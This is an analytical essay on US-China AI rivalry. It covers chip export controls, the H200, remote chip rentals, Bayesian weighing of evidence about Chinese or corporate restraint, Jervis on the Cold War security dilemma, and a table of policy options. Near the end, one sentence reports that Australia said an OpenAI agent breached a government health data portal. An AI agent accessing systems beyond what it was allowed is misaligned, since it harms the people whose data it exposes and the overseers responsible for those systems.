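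China's response to the H200 is harder to interpret. AsiaOne reports that on 20 November the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, spoke of a "paucity of orders" from the Chinese "as they try to build out their own chip stack". If China had turned to its own chips only because it could not get American ones, it should have ordered more H200s when Washington relaxed the rules. The small number of orders and Beijing's own limits on importing the chip suggest that independence is now a goal in itself.

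However, a government that feared another cut-off would also order few chips. Nvidia had designed an earlier chip, the H20, to comply with American rules, but Washington banned its export in April 2025 before allowing sales again that summer. A Chinese company that rebuilt its systems around the H200 would risk a similar ban. The few orders are therefore evidence that China would not simply buy the best chip on offer, but we cannot tell from them whether it wants independence for its own sake or because it fears the United States.

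Chinese companies could also rent access to American chips abroad. Singh, in *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips*, cites an estimate that such rentals could provide a quarter of China's AI capacity by the end of 2026. Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher, claims that DeepSeek, Moonshot and others trained their latest models on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which are better than the H200 and barred from export to China. If he is right, some companies may not have bought the H200 because they could already use something better. The November rule should make this easier to judge, because if H200 orders rise as rentals decline, commercial convenience probably explains much of the earlier shortfall in orders.

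The controls have also divided Chinese companies' interests. The day after the November announcement, shares in China's largest contract chipmaker, SMIC, rose by as much as 9 per cent because investors expected more demand for domestic chips. Shares in the AI developer Z.ai fell by 6.8 per cent. Lifting the controls would now help Z.ai but threaten some of SMIC's new business. Even if Beijing believed an American offer to lift them, it would have a stronger reason to keep protecting its chipmakers than it had before 2022.

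### When the danger is real

A justified response to a dangerous rival can produce the same sequence of moves as a spiral. Bessent said that American companies needed to keep their lead to defend against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks. If Chinese hackers are using such models, limiting China's access to the chips that train them may be sensible, even if Beijing reacts by building more chip plants. That reaction would not mean that the limits had created the threat.

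To tell a real threat from a misperceived one, an analyst can check whether a government's response rises and falls with the danger. The United States loosened its controls in January 2026 as part of a wider trade truce, and tightened them in November after a scandal. Neither decision coincided with a known change in Chinese military aims, so trade and domestic politics seem to have influenced both at least as much as the danger did. This doesn't show that the threat was misperceived, because a government can respond erratically to a real one.

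The views of countries outside the rivalry can also help show whether the danger is real. Triolo says Washington drew Japan and the Netherlands into the chip controls against their will. If Chinese AI were an obvious military danger, America's allies should have needed less persuasion. Their reluctance is only weak evidence against the danger, though, because both countries sell chipmaking equipment to China and lose money when they stop.

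The most useful evidence would come from a long period in which one side eased the pressure. A rival acting from fear should relax a little, while one acting from ambition should keep going or speed up. The recent truce was too short to test this, because leaders agreed to it in 2025 and it was due to expire in January 2027, while a chip plant takes years to build and pay for. A Chinese official who believed every American promise in the truce would still have had good reason to keep building. A written five-year suspension of some controls would be a better test, if China published its chip spending over that period. If spending kept rising, the cause could be ambition or the new interests of China's chipmakers, but fear of the controls would be a less convincing explanation.

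## Weighing the evidence in a worked assessment

An official who has to choose a policy this year must combine the evidence available now, most of which is weak. She can't wait five years to see how China would respond to a suspension of chip controls. If she writes down how much weight she gives each piece of evidence, colleagues who disagree can see which of her judgements they dispute.

Suppose an analyst for the US government has two hypotheses about China. Either it would restrain itself if it were sure the United States would too, or it would race regardless. She starts at even odds and multiplies them by the likelihood ratio of each piece of evidence. The figures are illustrative, since nobody has measured these ratios.

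| Evidence | Illustrative weight | Odds that China would restrain itself if sure | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | – | 1 to 1 | 0.50 |
| The national plan has no AGI target | 2 to 1 for restraint | 2 to 1 | 0.67 |
| Company leaders want AGI | 3 to 2 for racing | 1.33 to 1 | 0.57 |
| The state has not pooled computing power for AGI | 2 to 1 for restraint | 2.67 to 1 | 0.73 |

The company leaders' ambitions count only slightly, because they could want AGI regardless of what their government thinks. The final odds are 2 × 2/3 × 2, or 8 to 3, a probability of 8/11.

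In the earlier assurance game, restraint makes sense if the other side is at least 2/3 likely to restrain itself, so on these figures she should recommend it. But 0.73 is only slightly above that threshold, and it is the chance that China would hold back if it were sure the United States would too. If she thinks a willing China is only 90 per cent likely to trust American restraint, the chance that it holds back falls to 0.65, and she should recommend racing.

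### Evidence that overlaps

Even if China did trust the United States, she may have counted the same fact twice. Multiplying the ratios is correct only if the pieces of evidence are independent under each hypothesis. Independence would mean that if she already knew China was a determined racer, learning that its plan had no AGI target wouldn't change how likely she thought China was to pool its computing power.

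It should probably change her mind. The same leaders approve national plans and influence where chips go. If they want AGI but think it is 15 years away, they have little reason to set a target or build one giant cluster now, but they could still be determined to race later.

Suppose, again with illustrative figures, that a willing restrainer would leave its computing power unpooled 60 per cent of the time and a determined racer 30 per cent, which gives the ratio of 2 to 1. Among governments whose plans have no AGI target, the figures might be 65 and 50 per cent. Once she has counted the plan, the lack of pooling favours a willing restrainer by only 1.3 to 1. The odds fall to 1.73 to 1 and the probability to 0.63, which is below 2/3.

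Her recommendation therefore depends on how much two pieces of evidence overlap. Restraint is the better choice only if the lack of pooling counts at least 1.5 to 1, and nobody could reliably tell 1.5 from 1.3.

The lack of pooling may also deserve less weight. China Daily's *National computing grid to become 'public utility'* (2026) quotes Gao Wen, director of Peng Cheng Laboratory, as saying at a conference in July that about 70 per cent of the work of pooling the country's computing resources was complete, by which he meant that a shared database covered about that share of them. He thought it could take one or two decades for computing jobs to move freely between providers. Pooling of this kind is still far from giving the chips to one AGI developer. But at the same conference the state-backed manufacturer Sugon announced that it had completed a cluster of 100,000 Chinese-made accelerators,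 and a government roadmap described in *China’s 2030 roadmap puts 6G and computing networks in focus* (2026) calls for clusters of more than 10,000. If a single developer got the whole Sugon cluster for AGI research, the official would have to count computing power as evidence for racing.

Overlap is easy to miss when a new document repeats an old fact. According to China Daily's *Use of AI to expand across industries* (2026), planning officials said in November that China would spread AI across industries to create new sources of growth. If she counted this as another piece of 2 to 1 evidence for restraint, her estimate would rise from 0.63 to 0.78, even though the officials had only restated existing policy. An article in The Wire China argues that China's leaders have yet to make AGI a national priority or target. This interprets Chinese policy, so she shouldn't count it as a new fact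 about that policy.

She could make the same mistake in the other direction. According to Brookings, Chinese AI companies discuss AGI less than American ones do, with exceptions such as Liang Wenfeng of DeepSeek and Eddie Wu of Alibaba. ChinaTalk's *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement* adds Zhang Peng, the chief executive of Z.ai, who wants to build a "brain" and give it hands and feet so that it can learn by acting on the world. Counting the three men separately, at 3 to 2 each, would lower her estimate from 0.63 to 0.44. But they compete for the same investors and researchers, which gives each a reason to talk like the others. Their statements together may therefore deserve little more weight than one man's.

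Johnson would dispute the weight given to the plan, since he thinks a determined racer could easily have published the same one. If the plan counts 1 to 1, it has no effect on the probability. The lack of pooling then no longer repeats evidence already counted, so it can count 2 to 1 again, but the probability is still only 0.57.

### What a test can add

Suppose she puts the probability that China is willing to restrain itself at 0.63, and the United States proposes that each government let the other's inspectors check how one large data centre uses its chips. She thinks a China willing to restrain itself would accept 60 per cent of the time, and a China determined to race 20 per cent. If China accepts and lets the inspectors in, that counts 3 to 1 for restraint and raises her estimate to 0.84. If it refuses, that counts 2 to 1 for racing and lowers her estimate to 0.46. She would recommend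 restraint if China accepts and racing if it refuses.

Suppose she instead reads another policy document, which could count 1.1 to 1 in either direction. Her estimate would become 0.66 or 0.61, and she would recommend racing either way, so reading it could not improve this decision. She would need 12 such documents, all on the same side and none repeating another, to learn as much as she would from China's acceptance.

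The value of the test follows from the payoffs of the assurance game. Without the test, she recommends racing, which has an expected payoff of 2.63. With it, there is a 45 per cent chance that China accepts, in which case restraint has a payoff of 3.35, and a 55 per cent chance that it refuses, in which case racing has a payoff of 2.46. The weighted average is 2.87, so the test is worth running if its drawbacks lower the payoff by less than about 0.23. Those drawbacks would include any secrets the inspectors learned.

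All this depends on a determined racer having something to lose by taking the step. The presidents' November understanding about people and military AI would count roughly 1 to 1, because a determined racer could agree to it about as easily as a willing restrainer. Beijing might also refuse inspectors because it feared spying, so the example assumes that a willing restrainer would refuse 40 per cent of the time.

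An exchange of inspections has another advantage over reading, because Chinese inspectors would see an American data centre and Beijing would learn something about American restraint. Once China accepts, the official needs to be only about 80 per cent confident that a willing China would trust the United States, whereas at 0.73 she needed to be about 92 per cent confident.

### The same steps for two companies

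An OpenAI manager could make the same calculation about Anthropic, again with illustrative figures. He starts at even odds and gives no weight to Anthropic's calls for a slower industry, because they require little sacrifice. He counts its winter training delay as 3 to 2 for restraint, its support for a compulsory waiting period as 4 to 3 for restraint, and its limits on what outside evaluators could see as 5 to 4 for racing. The combined odds of restraint are 1.6 to 1, or a probability of 0.62. If the delay and the support for a waiting period partly reflect the same wish for a good reputation, so that the support counts only 1.1 to 1, the probability falls to 0.57.

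That overlap may not matter here, because a company that holds back alone has a fair chance of catching up. If that lowers the threshold to 1/2, both estimates exceed it. In a prisoner's dilemma, though, no estimate would be high enough. He should therefore spend more effort on estimating the payoffs than on interpreting Anthropic's essays.

He also has more than one rival. If OpenAI can risk holding back only when Anthropic and Google both do, and each has an independent 0.62 chance of doing so, the chance that both will is 0.38. The joint chance would be higher if both companies had a shared reason to hold back, such as expecting the same law.

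Public warnings from other companies wouldn't change his estimate much. VOA reports that on 22 November Alexandr Wang, now Meta's chief AI officer, wrote in an essay that researchers would need to depart from the "default path" to keep people in control of superintelligence. Less than two years earlier, as head of Scale AI, he had told President Trump that America must win "the AI war". Wang may have changed his mind, but Meta gave up nothing when he published the essay.

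### How the exercise can fail

The starting odds can decide the recommendation. Two officials might give all the Chinese evidence the same weights, with the lack of pooling at 1.3 to 1, but start at 20 and 80 per cent. They would finish at 30 and 87 per cent. Even an accepted inspection would bring the sceptic only to 57 per cent, so he would still recommend racing. Near the threshold of 2/3, even a small difference can change the recommendation. An official who started at 54 per cent instead of 50 would finish just above the threshold and recommend restraint, though nobody has grounds for such precision. It is worth running the calculation from several starting points and treating the result as unsettled if the recommendation changes.

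A government's silence about AGI is weak evidence of restraint if a government that was racing would also keep silent. A commenter in *China declares AGI development to be a part of 5 year plan* points out that general AI gets less than half a sentence in a 140-page document. Suppose a government willing to hold back would leave an AGI target out 80 per cent of the time. If a government determined to race would do so 40 per cent of the time, the omission favours restraint by 2 to 1. If the racing government would hide its project, and so also leave the target out 80 per cent of the time, the omission is evidence for neither restraint nor a secret project.

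Analysts also go wrong when they treat a country as a single decision-maker. Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says* reports that the Treasury and the National Security Council directed and wrote the November restrictions on remote access to chips, although the Commerce Department issued them. The treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, is also the lead American official on maintaining relations with China. A Chinese analyst who made this mistake would struggle to explain why the department arranging talks on AI was also drafting new restrictions. In the same month, Representative Yassamin Ansari called on Congress to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence, while Trump promised to oppose anything that would "control or stifle" it.

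Jervis, in *Psychology and Security*, suggests that in foreign policy states "may be reacting more to themselves than to others", because leaders want to keep power and departments bargain with one another. An official judging China should therefore ask who there could order a slowdown, whether the companies would obey, and who would lose by it. Company leaders' ambitions matter only to the extent that those leaders can influence the government or avoid its control.

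The observer's actions can also change the evidence. Kendra Schaefer, in the DigiChina forum, reads the Five-Year Plan as a sign that American chip controls are pushing China to get more out of the computing power it has. Some of the Chinese computing policy the official sees is therefore a response to Washington. Suppose that, without the controls, a determined racer would build its own chip industry 60 per cent of the time and a willing restrainer 30 per cent. Chinese chip plants would then favour racing by 2 to 1. If the controls raise those figures to 95 and 90 per cent, the plants are almost no evidence either way. An official who forgot about the controls would lower her estimate that China is a willing restrainer from 0.63 to 0.46 because of chip plants her own government had helped to bring about.

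Leaders find this error hard to avoid because they rarely see their own behaviour as others do. Jervis gives the example of North Korea, which American officials believe broke its nuclear agreements of 1994 and 2005. He thinks there is much truth in this, but the officials don't appreciate how far the United States also went back on its word, especially over the 1994 agreement. Anyone who counted only the North Korean breaches would judge North Korea less open to agreement than the full record warrants.

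### What the archives showed about the Cold War

Historians can check judgements of this kind about the Cold War because they have since read many of the secret files. In *Was the Cold War a Security Dilemma?* (2001), Jervis used those files to ask whether the superpowers had mainly feared each other. If they had, he expected the records to show leaders on both sides who regretted the hostility, worried about defending what they had, and would have welcomed ways to keep things as they were.

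Jervis found that this was only partly true of the Americans and hardly true of the Soviets. He concluded that the root of the conflict was, at best, a clash of social systems. Soviet leaders expected communism to spread and thought they had a duty to help it, although the archives had revealed no serious plan for an unprovoked attack on western Europe. The United States would gladly have kept the world as it was, but it didn't believe that was possible, so it tried to reduce Soviet influence instead. Jervis saw little reason to think even the best diplomacy could have ended the Cold War before Soviet beliefs changed under Gorbachev.

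The conclusion surprised readers who knew Jervis as the leading theorist of the security dilemma. In *The Stunning Impact of Bob Jervis*, Gavin recalls asking him, "If the Cold War is not a security dilemma, then what is?" Jervis answered with his own questions.

He did find that fear drove parts of the conflict. After the mid-1960s, both sides kept adding nuclear weapons because they dreaded falling behind, rather than to gain politically from superiority. The Soviet Union also arranged its army in eastern Europe for attack, which frightened the West and made the Soviets less safe. Few civilian leaders in Moscow knew much about this posture. So even if the United States and China have incompatible aims overall, they may still be racing by mistake in some areas. Ken Booth and Nicholas Wheeler make a similar point in H-Diplo's *Tribute to the Life, Scholarship, and Legacy of Robert Jervis*,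 noting that the superpowers sought security together through nuclear arms control while trying to undermine each other elsewhere. The official would do better to run separate calculations for AGI, military drones and the chip market than to produce one figure for China.

Jervis's findings also bear on how the official should interpret Chinese restraint. Stalin passed up some chances to expand, most obviously in Greece, but he held back mainly when he expected a strong Western response. He approved the North Korean invasion of South Korea in 1950 because he was convinced the United States would not resist. Likewise, a government that is short of chips and far behind may forgo a crash programme more because of its circumstances than its wishes. She would learn more if China held back when it thought it could win.

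Even open archives did not fully answer the central question. The Soviet documents gave no sign that Moscow would have reciprocated conceivable American gestures, but Jervis warned that complete records might not show how it would have responded to offers nobody made. Whether China would hold back if it were sure of the United States is the same kind of question. Jervis also changed his mind about the Cold War over his career, despite having so many files. An official with no Chinese files therefore shouldn't base national policy on the difference between 0.63 and 0.73.

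### Choosing a policy without knowing

At an estimate of 0.63, the expected payoff is 2.63 for racing and 2.54 for restraint. These are so close that the official may gain more by changing the payoffs than by refining her estimate. In 1978 Jervis argued that cooperation is more likely when being exploited does less harm. If better defences raised the payoff for restraining alone from 0 to 1, the expected payoff of restraint would rise to 2.90, making it the better choice.

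| Measure | If the rival would hold back when sure | If the rival would race regardless |
|---|---|---|
| A channel for reporting AI accidents | Keeps an accident from looking like an attack | Does the same |
| Protecting models from theft and public services from hacking | Makes restraint less risky | Preserves a lead and limits damage |
| Developing ways to inspect chips | Allows each side to check a joint slowdown | Exposes cheating, and may allow an enforced deal |
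| A small matched concession | Builds trust | Reveals the rival's aims at limited cost |
| Broad limits on a rival's chips | Give it a reason to race | May preserve a lead |
| A crash programme to reach AGI | Starts an avoidable race | May prevent defeat, if control holds |
| A long pause without inspections | May begin joint restraint | Gives away the lead |

The first four measures make sense under either hypothesis, because even a government determined to win the race would want to avoid a war over a malfunction. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Kyle Chan of Brookings gives the example of an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital, and his colleague Melanie Sisson says that both leaders should hear quickly about an incident affecting nuclear command systems. Other countries face the danger too, since Australia has said that an OpenAI agent breached one of its government's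 health data portals.

Better security is useful whatever the rival wants, as long as it is defensive. Fixing a hospital's software threatens nobody, but stockpiling ways to break into other people's networks would alarm a frightened rival. Inspection methods are worth developing even if the rival now prefers to race alone, because they could make a joint slowdown enforceable, though they would not help in deadlock.

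Chip limits are harder to justify without a view of the rival's aims, because they can help push a rival into a race it would not otherwise have joined. They also have to work, and Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* casts doubt on that, reporting that the gap between the two countries' best models shrank from 12–14 months to about two or three while the controls grew tighter. Epoch AI's average of seven months suggests a larger gap, and China might have caught up faster without the controls. An official who thinks the rival is probably determined to race could still favour limits on the chips most useful for weapons and hacking, with published conditions for lifting them, so that a rival racing out of fear would have a way out.

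A long pause without inspections relies instead on the rival also pausing. Jervis warned that cooperative policies can bring disaster if the other side doesn't cooperate, and a government that has stopped training may not learn in time that its rival has not. Short pauses, each extended only after an inspection, would limit the loss. The inspections would have to continue even if the rival was sincere at the start. Jervis's *Psychology and Security* notes that a country may seek nuclear weapons only for its own safety and grow more ambitious once it has them. A country that gained a clear lead in AI might do the same.
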